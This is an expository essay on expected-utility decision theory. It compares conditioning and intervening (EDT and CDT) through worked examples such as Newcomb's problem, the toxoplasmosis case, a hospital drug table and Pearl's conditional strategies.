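# Writing decision problems as expected-utility maximisation: what the formulas can and cannot express

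## What an expected-utility formula has to specify

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should depend on its beliefs and desires. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the option's possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The rule grew out of the study of gambling. Pascal and Fermat corresponded about a gambler's expected winnings in 1654. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging what the winnings are worth to the gambler instead of the money itself, since extra money usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. Economists now use the rule to explain the demand for insurance, and philosophers treat it as a leading account of practical rationality.

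The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't specify what the alternatives are or where the probabilities come from. Two agents can therefore both follow it, agree on every fact, and still disagree completely about what to choose in a particular case.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of choosing between living on a boat for a year and staying in one's home town. These two options are the acts, the things the agent can do. The states are features of the world that matter to the choice and lie outside the agent's control. Here, the boat is seaworthy in one state and not in the other. An act and a state together produce an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage. The agent has a credence in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the agent wants it.

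| | Seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Not seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The boat wins, and it goes on winning as long as the credence in "seaworthy" stays above 4/9.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If 200 is replaced by 150, the agent still likes a sound boat best and a leaky one least, but the boat's expected utility is now 85 and it is no longer the best choice. The numbers therefore need a source, which is usually the agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, and this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble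 with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the person's preferences fix the ratios between differences in utility.

### The general formula

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule, following Gibbard and Harper, with its most contested part left blank. In words close to theirs: choose the option x that maximises

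Σ U(o) × P(o supposing x; i)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o. Anyone who wants a number out of this has to fill in five things.

- The options, whatever x ranges over. In the boat example these are single actions. They could also be policies, rules that give an action for every observation the agent might make, or the possible outputs of a computation.
- The supposition rule, which turns an option into probabilities for outcomes by fixing what changes and what stays the same when the agent supposes x.
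- The information i, meaning which observations the probabilities already take into account.
- The utilities U, including what they attach to: final wealth, a whole history, the act itself.
- The rule that combines utilities with probabilities. Here it is multiplication and addition, though other rules exist.

An option's prospect is the probability distribution over outcomes that the formula assigns to that option. "Strategy" can refer loosely to any way of acting, whether or not a given formula can represent it.

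The boat table filled in most of these blanks implicitly. It used the same credence of 0.5 in both rows, which amounts to a supposition rule on which supposing that the agent moves aboard doesn't change how likely the boat is to be seaworthy. That is sensible for most boats, but it would be a mistake if, say, living aboard meant that the agent found and fixed the leaks.

### Lotteries, acts or propositions

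Three classic frameworks fill the blanks differently, and most published decision problems descend from one of them.

| Framework | What the agent ranks | Value of an option | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) | Lotteries over outcomes | Σ u(o) × p(o) | They come with the lottery |
| Savage (1954) | Acts, each a function from states to outcomes | Σ u(f(s)) × P(s) | Preferences between acts fix them |
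| Jeffrey (1965) | Propositions, including "I do x" | Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p) | Preferences constrain them without fixing them |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known. Their theorem concerns an agent who can compare any two lotteries, whose comparisons are transitive, and who meets two further conditions. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and some third thing C is at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place. An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem contains no acts or states, so it cannot determine which lottery an agent would face by moving onto a boat. Anyone who writes a problem this way must already have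 worked out which lottery each act would lead to.

Savage wanted to derive probabilities from an agent's preferences. If an agent would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, the agent presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage showed that enough preferences of this kind determine a unique probability for every set of states, along with the utilities. His theory treats every function from states to outcomes as an act and requires the agent to have preferences over all of them, even those that seem impossible, such as an act that yields a wet stroll whether or not it rains.

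For Jeffrey, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has credences and desires about all of them. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Its desirability (Des in the table) is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probability given the act. Unlike Savage's formula, Jeffrey's needs no impossible acts and gives the same answer however finely the modeller divides the possibilities. But two quite different probability functions may fit the same preferences, and the agent has to assign probabilities to its own choices, which some philosophers think a deliberating agent cannot sensibly do.

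Practical users of expected utility treat probabilities and utilities as inputs and compute what to prefer. On the orthodox reading of Savage and Jeffrey, preferences instead come first and the numbers only summarise them, so an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, defends the practical approach and derives norms of preference from probabilities and utilities. Someone who writes down a decision problem in order to solve it is taking the same approach, whatever axioms they cite, so their numbers are substantive claims about the agent and can be wrong.

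### When the states depend on the act

Savage's formula gives each state the same probability, P(s), whatever the act. This is harmless only if the act makes no difference to which state obtains. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with a student deciding whether to study for an exam.

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

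Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if she fails, so it dominates studying, meaning that it does better in every state. No single credence q in passing can reverse this, because not studying has the higher expected utility by 6 − 2q, which is never less than 4.

The argument would show that nobody should ever study, so it must be wrong. The mistake is in the choice of columns. Suppose the student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Weighting each row by its own probabilities gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

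This row-by-row weighting is Jeffrey's solution, whereas Savage redrew the table so that the states don't depend on the act. For the student, suitable states describe how the exam result responds to studying. The credences below reproduce the 90% and 20%, assuming that studying never causes anyone to fail.

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
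|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |

Not studying no longer dominates, because studying now does better in the middle column, and the totals match Jeffrey's. Thoma finds Jeffrey's repair more elegant because it works on the table as the agent first drew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory adds the stronger objection to Savage that redrawing the table requires the modeller to know already which states the agent regards as independent of the acts, when the agent's beliefs were supposed to be the theory's output.

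An easy way to check another person's table is to ask whether each column's probability would be the same in every row. A dominance argument that makes all effort or all precaution look pointless usually relies on a table where some column's probability changes from row to row.

But "the same in every row" is ambiguous. Schwarz distinguishes three kinds of independence. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. It is probabilistically independent if learning of the act would leave the credence in the state unchanged, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's original columns are logically independent of the acts, which is why the table looked acceptable. "Will pass" is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of them, so the student doesn't have to decide which of those two kinds matters.

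### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two tests give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has since gone away, put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, her predictions have been right 99% of the time.

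| | Predicted one box (B full) | Predicted two boxes (B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice is excellent evidence about what is in box B but has no effect on it. So the columns are probabilistically dependent on the acts but causally independent of them.

One way to specify the probability in the general formula is to condition on the action, writing P(outcome | action). This supposes an option by treating it as something learned. We assume that the 99% figure holds whichever choice the agent makes and that utility equals dollars.

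- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Conditioning makes the expected utility of taking one box ninety times that of taking both. With these prizes, taking one box still has the higher expected utility at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

The other way to suppose an option is by intervention, written P(outcome | do(action)), which sets the action and cuts its links to its causes. Whatever led the predictor to her prediction stays as it was, so the agent's credence q that box B is full is the same in both rows.

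- One box: 1,000,000 × q
- Both boxes: 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q, so the agent does not need to know q. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent maximises expected utility conditional on the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent maximises expected utility under an intervention on the action, or under some equivalent causal supposition.

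Proponents of EDT and CDT can agree on every fact in the story, including that the contents of box B are settled, that taking box A adds $1,000, and that most people who leave it behind go home with a million. They disagree about which prospect to assign to "take both boxes". Under EDT it is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, while under CDT it is an even chance of each if q is one half. James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both theories, and said the dispute is about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote this phrase, defend a third way of specifying the prospect, in which the agent supposes a different output of its own decision procedure and lets the prediction vary with it.

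Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which prospect is the right one, and Schwarz sees no consensus in sight. The obvious argument for taking one box is that one-boxers leave rich. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers were rich before they chose. Schwarz compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they bought the ticket. Schwarz also gives an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't use a formula. A friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well will advise taking both boxes, whether B is full or empty. An agent who knows in advance what a fully informed friend would say seems to have no reason to wait for the advice. One-boxers have to hold that it is rational in this case to act against the advice they know such a friend would give, which counts against their view. The difficulty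 for two-boxers is that, on their view, the rational choice predictably leaves people with a thousandth of what the irrational choice brings.

The case for taking both boxes does not depend on dominance reasoning. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false, and they defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

### Scoring a prospect, choosing a prospect, and choosing over time

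Disputes about decision theories often go wrong because people answer different questions. Ihor Kendiukhov argued on the forum LessWrong that rational agents need not satisfy the independence condition, then asked readers how an agent should evaluate a prospect (a probability distribution over outcomes). Many replied with views about which prospect to use. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore separates three questions: how to score a prospect, which prospect to assign to each option, and how choices at different times should fit together.

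Von Neumann and Morgenstern address only how to score prospects. The usual debate over Newcomb's problem is only about which prospect to use for each action, since both camps then score it by expected utility. Separating these two questions matters in practice because different answers can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent might condition on the action, as EDT requires, but rank prospects by their worst possible outcome. The worst outcome is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so this agent takes both. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell this agent from a causal decision theorist.

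The question about time arises when an agent chooses, learns something, and chooses again. Kendiukhov lists four familiar answers. A naive agent solves the problem afresh at each point and makes early plans without fully allowing for later changes of mind. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will choose and plans around them. A resolute agent updates its beliefs but carries out the plan it made earlier. An updateless agent evaluates whole policies *ex ante*, with the probabilities it held before any observation. Resolute and updateless agents can behave identically in some problems, but resoluteness means sticking to an earlier plan, while updatelessness concerns the point of view from which the agent evaluates policies.

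In the general formula, the scoring question covers the utilities and the combining rule, and the prospect question covers the supposition rule. The question about time mostly concerns the information i and whether the options are actions or policies. Regarding i, Kendiukhov warns that supposing an act in order to compare it with others differs from learning that something has happened, and that a complete theory needs a rule for each. EDT makes the two easy to confuse because it uses conditional probability for both.

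Kendiukhov argues more broadly that the three answers constrain one another. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and reapplies that weighting whenever news arrives, can abandon a plan it preferred an hour earlier. This reversal does not happen if the agent uses the same weighting but fixes its plan at the start and keeps to it. So it is hard to call a scoring rule coherent or incoherent on its own. This seems right, and is a reason to write down all the parts of a formula before criticising any one of them.

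### Three senses of "express"

Complaints that a formula "cannot express" some strategy run together three different failures.

A formula can state a strategy if the strategy is among the options. Suppose a surveyor would inspect the boat's hull for free and never makes a mistake. The plan "move aboard only if the hull is sound" is then worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, compared with 110 for simply moving aboard. Maximising over the two rows of the boat table will never produce this plan, because neither row represents it. This problem usually shows up when someone can describe in plain words a better course of action than any the formula returns, and the solution is to add more options.

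A formula can *separate* two strategies if it can give them different values. Suppose someone in Newcomb's problem cares only about whether box B is full. Under intervention, the probability of a full box is q whether they take one box or both, so the two strategies tie, whatever numbers this person attaches to "full" and "empty". Under conditioning, the probability is 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both, so the values differ. The list of strategies is the same in both cases, so whether the formula can separate them depends on the supposition rule.

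A formula can *select* a strategy if some utilities make that strategy optimal. Let utility be any function of money that always rises with more of it. Under intervention, taking both boxes beats taking one by

q × [U($1,001,000) − U($1,000,000)] + (1 − q) × [U($1,000) − U($0)]

and both brackets are positive. No such utility function selects one-boxing, even though the formula states one-boxing and values it differently from its rival. Conditioning can select either act. With utility equal to dollars it selects one box. For someone who badly needs the first $1,000 and has little use for the rest, with utilities of 0, 99, 99.5 and 100 for the four amounts from smallest to largest, one box scores 98.505 and both boxes score 99.01.

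Which strategies a formula can select also depends on which utilities the modeller allows. If utilities may attach to the act itself, an agent who takes enough satisfaction in leaving the $1,000 behind will one-box under intervention too. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every option optimal. A claim that a formula can or cannot select a strategy therefore means little unless the modeller also states which utilities are permitted and whether a tied option counts as selected.

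## Conditioning on an action or intervening on it

An agent can condition on an action using only probabilities, but intervening on one also requires knowing what causes what. A causal graph is the usual way to represent this knowledge. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

### Deleting the action's own factor

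Each variable in a causal graph has a probability distribution given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph with three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and an outcome o. The hidden state influences both the action and the outcome, and the action influences the outcome, so

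P(s, a, o) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

Intervening on the action then takes three steps.

1. Write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable, as above.
2. Delete the action's own factor, P(a | s), which describes how the hidden state affects what the agent does.
3. Put the chosen action in wherever a still appears.

This leaves P(s) × P(o | s, a). Summing over the hidden states gives the prospect under intervention, shown here above its rival:

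- Intervening: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)
- Conditioning: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

The two formulas differ only in the last term, the credence in the hidden state. When the action is no evidence about that state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the formulas agree, which is why most everyday problems don't require choosing between them.

### Toxoplasmosis and the smoking lesion

The traditional case where the formulas disagree is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Readers find it hard to forget that smoking really does cause cancer, so Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, replaced the lesion with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection people can catch from cats. In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and makes them ill.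 Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it raises utility by 1, having the parasite lowers utility by 10, and petting doesn't transmit the parasite.

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −9 | 1 |
| Don't pet it | −10 | 0 |

Half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, 80% of those who pet the kitten and 20% of those who don't are infected.

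| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet it | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

Petting has a utility 1 higher than not petting in each column of the first table, and intervening preserves that advantage. When we condition instead, the probability of infection is 0.6 higher given petting than given not petting, which lowers petting's relative expected utility by 6. With these utilities, an EDT agent would pet the kitten only if that difference in probability were below 0.1.

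Most people think the agent should pet the kitten, since holding back does nothing about the parasite. Everitt and colleagues agree, but they also favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and they conclude that neither EDT nor CDT can be the final answer. Their test is which choice wins, meaning which gets the most utility, but they apply it unevenly. People who leave the kitten alone do better on average, just as one-boxers do. Petting the kitten wins only if we compare people with the same hidden state, and by that comparison taking both boxes wins too. Anyone who wants to pet the kitten and take one box needs a further reason to treat the two correlations differently, and functional decision theory is one attempt to give one.

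### What a joint distribution leaves out

Suppose a hospital gave a drug to half its patients and kept these records.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high inflammation | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery with high inflammation | 50% | 40% |
| Recovery with low inflammation | 90% | 80% |
| Recovery overall | 58% | 72% |

The doctors may have measured inflammation first and given the drug mainly to the worst cases, which would make inflammation a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the result. Or they may have given the drug at random, and it caused the inflammation. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, so every conditional probability is too.

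The effect of prescribing the drug depends on whether the inflammation came first or the drug caused it. If inflammation came first, intervening deletes the factor that describes the doctors' habits, and half the patients have high inflammation whatever anyone prescribes. The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% without it. If the drug causes the inflammation, the drug has no parents in the graph, so deleting its factor changes no other probability. The recovery rates stay at 58% with the drug and 72% without it, so the hospital should stop using it.

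Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, makes the same point about education, ability and lifetime earnings. If education and earnings are independent once we know someone's ability, ability may cause both, or education may cause ability, which in turn causes earnings. Sending more people to college raises earnings only if education causes ability. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent's model of the world as a probability distribution plus a causal structure.

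But the drug example doesn't refute EDT. The 58% and 72% describe patients whose doctors had seen the measurement. If a doctor hasn't seen it and has no other clue to the patient's condition, her choice is no evidence about inflammation. If inflammation came first, her credence that it is high is 0.5 whether she prescribes or not, and conditioning gives her 70% and 60%. It is a mistake to treat frequencies from other people's choices as the agent's own conditional credences.

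### Can everyone use the same formula?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced. On their view, everyone can maximise conditional expected utility, and people disagree only about whether to condition on the event that the agent pets the kitten or on an intervention that brings this event about. In a medical trial, the researchers decide who takes a pill, so taking it no longer indicates that someone looks after their health. An agent who sees her own choice as an intervention like this puts the probability of infection at 0.5 whatever she does, and pets the kitten. An agent who thinks the parasite influences her choice as it influences everyone else's uses 0.8 and 0.2, and doesn't pet the kitten. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended the proposal to further decision problems.

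This explains why each side finds its own answer obvious, but it makes the decision depend on a question about free will. Suppose the agent has credence c that her choice is an intervention, whichever option she chooses. The difference in the probability of infection shrinks to 0.6 × (1 − c), so she should pet the kitten only if c is above 5/6. It is odd that she should need to be so confident, since the kitten can't infect her.

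In the blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three objections. One is that an intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the action that is independent of the other causes in the graph, and there may be no such cause. For example, a robot's program might fully determine its choice, and a predictor might make mistakes only because she has an imperfect view of the program, yet the robot would still have a decision to make.

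Even where an independent cause exists, it may have nothing to do with the agent's decision. Random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles might sometimes make them take one box. These count as interventions, but the agent doesn't control them.

The third objection, which Schwarz credits to Reuben Stern, is that conditioning on an intervention can still produce a spurious correlation. Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, gives an example with the same arithmetic. Two coins come from a factory whose coins all have the same bias, either a 90% chance of heads or a 90% chance of tails, and the agent thinks the two biases are equally likely. The tosses don't influence each other. Yet seeing the first coin land heads raises the agent's credence that the second coin will land heads from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because it is evidence about the factory's bias.

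Now suppose an agent is equally unsure between two causal models. An intervention to smoke and a good outcome each have a 90% chance in one model and a 10% chance in the other. In both models, neither event affects the other. Conditional on the intervention, the good outcome again has a probability of 0.82, so the agent would smoke to get the good outcome even though smoking does not cause it.

This mistake is easy to make because P(o | do(a)) looks like an ordinary conditional probability. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) follows Hitchcock in pointing out that do(a) isn't an event in the original distribution. Deleting a factor to get a new distribution is a different operation from learning that someone intervened.

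### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist Decision Theory*, avoids the problem by adapting David Lewis's version of CDT. Lewis's formula uses dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The agent values an act under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by her credence in each. In Stern's version the hypotheses K are causal models:

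EU(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(o | do(a), K) × U(o)

where the outer sum runs over hypotheses and the inner one over outcomes. The weight is P(K) and not P(K | a), so whatever the act reveals about K makes no difference. For the agent who is unsure between the two causal models, the good outcome gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as it should.

Schwarz argues that the do-operator is now redundant. Suppose one hypothesis is that the agent has the parasite and the other is that she doesn't. Ordinary conditioning within each gives −9 and 1 for petting, which average to −4, and −10 and 0 for not petting, which average to −5, the same averages that intervening gave. The figures match because the hidden state is part of the hypothesis. If the modeller instead uses a single hypothesis, with infection as a chance event inside it, conditioning gives −7 and −2 again and the do-operator is still needed.

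So the modeller needs causal knowledge, but can put it either into the arrows or into the list of hypotheses. Schwarz's option is close to the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms, and has the advantage that the modeller doesn't have to settle whether choices are ever interventions. The redrawn table for the student's exam already used this approach, since its columns, such as "passes only if she studies", were dependency hypotheses.

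An evidentialist can also use causal hypotheses as states, since Jeffrey's framework allows beliefs about any proposition. But she weights each hypothesis K by P(K | a), so she agrees with Lewis only when the act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. A table with causal hypotheses as its states may therefore belong to either theory, and a reader can tell which by checking whether their probabilities vary from row to row.

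### The tickle defence

Evidentialists also have a reply that needs no causal hypotheses. A parasite that makes people pet kittens presumably does so by making them want to. The agent can notice this urge, or "tickle", before she acts, and once she has, the act may give her no further evidence about the parasite. Ellery Eells developed this tickle defence in 1982. It keeps conditioning as the supposition rule and adds the urge to the information i.

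Suppose that 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people feel the urge. Of those who feel it, 87.5% pet the kitten, and of those who don't, 12.5% do, whether or not they are infected. These figures reproduce the original 80% and 20%. An agent who feels the urge now puts the probability of infection at 0.9 whatever she does:

- Pet the kitten: 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8
- Don't pet it: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9

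For an agent without the urge, the figures are 0 and −1. In both cases conditioning recommends petting the kitten.

The defence fails if the parasite also distorts the agent's reasoning in a way she can't detect, because petting then remains evidence of infection even after she has taken the urge into account. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem may likewise rely on something the agent can't feel. Vassend regards sophisticated versions of EDT as imitations of CDT, because in effect they hold confounders fixed. But an EDT agent who notices an urge needs no causal theory to justify using it, since she is only conditioning on everything she knows.

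### Does EDT rule out doing nothing?

Vassend argues that holding confounders fixed doesn't help in one kind of case. In his example, a computer occasionally freezes but otherwise works, its owner knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because doing so won't change the chance that it works and tinkering will lower that chance.

CDT can accommodate both claims. Vassend's formal example could describe a machine that works when its valve position matches a hidden pressure. Left alone, the valve follows the pressure and the machine nearly always works. Setting the valve by hand, to either position, deletes the factor that made it follow the pressure. If high and low pressure are equally likely, the machine then works only half the time. "Don't intervene" is a third option, which leaves the distribution unchanged. A modeller who lists only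 the two valve settings will miss it.

Vassend argues that the two claims contradict each other on EDT, because an unconditional probability is an average of conditional ones. Suppose the owner's credence that the computer will work next week is 2/3 overall, 2/3 if she leaves it alone, and 0.4 if she tinkers. These credences are inconsistent if she gives tinkering any probability, because the average of 2/3 and 0.4 is then below 2/3.

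This argument has a gap, because the average is exactly 2/3 if leaving the computer alone has probability 1. Vassend's proof multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of each act, and the inequality stays strict only if some kind of tinkering has a probability above zero. But he requires only that *some* assignment of probabilities to the acts fit the agent's credences, and he allows conditional probabilities for acts with probability zero. So both claims can hold for an agent whose unconditional credences give tinkering a probability of zero.

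The argument does apply to an owner who gives herself a 10% chance of tinkering. Her unconditional credence must be 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64, so leaving the computer alone counts as slightly good news. Vassend objects that she can then no longer set her unconditional credence to the observed frequency of 2/3. This seems a minor problem, because that frequency comes from a period when nobody was tinkering with the computer. It is better evidence for how the computer will behave if left alone than for her unconditional credence, and an EDT agent who uses it that way reaches the right decision.

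Vassend also considers an evidentialist who says it doesn't matter where her conditional probabilities come from. He answers that without restrictions on those probabilities, the difference between EDT and CDT almost disappears, since she could set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)).

This is mathematically correct. If we give each act any positive weight w(a) and define a distribution Q(a, o) = w(a) × P(o | do(a)), then conditioning in Q reproduces every prospect that intervening gives. Huber similarly argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Intervening can also reproduce what conditioning gives. A causalist who may draw any graph can make petting a cause of infection and give petting no causes of its own, and intervening then gives −7 and −2.

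But Q need not describe what the agent believes. Suppose she absent-mindedly pets the kitten and then notices what she has done. If her credence in being infected would rise to 0.8, she isn't using Q to learn from evidence, because petting is not evidence of infection under Q. The two theories agree about the kitten only if we may choose the probabilities to fit the verdict. EDT in its usual form doesn't allow this, because it uses the same credences for learning and for choosing, so the theories still disagree.

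### Recovering a causal graph from preferences

Savage derived probabilities from preferences between bets, and Schenone derives causal structure in a similar way. His agent first chooses which variables to set by intervention and then bets on the others, which reveals the agent's beliefs under that intervention. For example, someone betting on Mr Kane's lifetime earnings might bet differently after observing that he earned a degree than after forcing him to get one. On Schenone's definition, one variable causes another if changing the first affects the agent's bets on the second while the agent holds all the remaining variables fixed by intervention.

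Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention, that every state has a positive probability, that interventions don't alter the utilities, and that the model omits no common causes. He then adds three axioms:

- In any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group, so there are no causal loops.
- Each cause of a variable remains informative about it, whichever of the other causes the agent has observed or set.
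- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.

Given the background assumptions, these axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents the agent's preferences, and that graph is unique. Bets without interventions couldn't identify the graph, because they reveal only the joint distribution, and two graphs fit the hospital's records.

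A unique graph doesn't guarantee that deleting a factor gives the right probabilities. Schenone needs a fourth axiom for that, which says that once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it makes no difference whether she observed those values or set them. This axiom can fail, for example if employers pay less for a degree that someone was forced to take, even when ability is the same. The graph may then be correct while the do-operator overstates the effect of compulsory college on earnings.

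Schenone's agent makes money from bets about the variables, while a central bank cares about unemployment itself. Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024) attaches utility directly to an intervention's results and recovers the equations behind the graph as well as its arrows. Suppose that, in given circumstances, the bank is indifferent between setting an interest rate and setting the same rate while also fixing unemployment at 6%. If it cares about unemployment, it presumably expects the rate alone to produce 6% unemployment.

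### Signs of the wrong supposition rule

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists absurd results of conditioning where a modeller should intervene, such as patients avoiding the doctor to make serious illness less likely and people adjusting barometers to prevent storms. In both cases the agent changes an indicator without affecting what it indicates. Pearl also mentions doctors who recommend a drug for men and for women but not for a patient whose sex they don't know. In the hospital's records, the drug likewise does better at each level of inflammation but worse overall. Withholding it from a patient whose inflammation level is unknown is a mistake if inflammation came first, but not if the drug causes it. Whether such a reversal is an error therefore depends on whether the action can change the variable that divides the groups.

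Intervening on the wrong graph produces the opposite error, because it holds fixed something that the act would change. Suppose a doctor treats inflammation as a background condition when the drug causes it. She will calculate a recovery rate of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, and prescribe a drug that lowers recovery from 72% to 58%. The warning sign is that the calculation leaves out the action's main effect, as when the student concluded that studying couldn't help her pass.

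Readers can also tell which rule an author has used by comparing a column's probability across the rows, as with the student's exam. If the probability of a state that is already settled when the agent acts varies, the author has conditioned, and should be able to explain why the agent's choice is still evidence about the state, given everything she already knows about her own urges and reasons. If the probability stays the same, the remaining question is whether the state really is settled by then. Where a randomised trial exists, the author can compare its results with P(outcome | do(action)), since a coin toss determined who got the treatment and no hidden state influenced the coin.

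## Strategies that respond to evidence or to the agent's own inclination

The intervention do(X = x) sets an action to one value whatever else is true, so maximising over such interventions compares only constant actions. Suppose a disease has two equally common types. Treatment cures 90% of type-1 patients and 30% of type-0 patients. Without treatment, the two cure rates are swapped.

| | Type 1 | Type 0 | All patients |
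|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Treat no one | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Treat only type 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Treat only type 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A doctor who can test for the type should treat only type 1. But if her options are do(treat) and do(don't treat), the formula gives both a 60% cure rate and cannot express the best strategy. Conditioning on either action has the same defect. If she ran the test first and then compared the two actions for that patient, she would choose correctly. But she would still have no value for the whole strategy in advance, which she needs to decide whether a test that raises the cure rate by 30 percentage points is worth its price.

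### Replacing the action's factor

Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, extended the do-operator to strategies of the form do(X = g(Z)). Here Z is something the agent observes, and g is a rule that gives an action for each observation. The modeller deletes the action's own factor, as she would for a constant action, and puts the rule in its place. The result is

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ P(y | do(g(z)), z) × P(z)

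where the sum runs over the values of Z. Treating only type 1 gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as in the table.

A rule may also be random, giving each action x a probability P*(x | z) that depends on the observation. Then

P(y | P*) = Σ Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(x | z) × P(z)

with one sum over actions and one over observations. A doctor who gives each type its better option 80% of the time cures 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Both formulas need only P(y | do(x), z), the effect of a constant action among cases that share an observation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, get by with deterministic rules alone, by letting the agent observe a private random number and act on it.

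Random rules also cover strategies that interfere only sometimes. Pearl describes an action with a precondition, where the rule sets X if the condition holds and otherwise leaves X to respond to its usual causes. The owner of a machine that mostly regulates itself can then consider setting the valve by hand only if the alarm sounds, as well as always setting it or never touching it.

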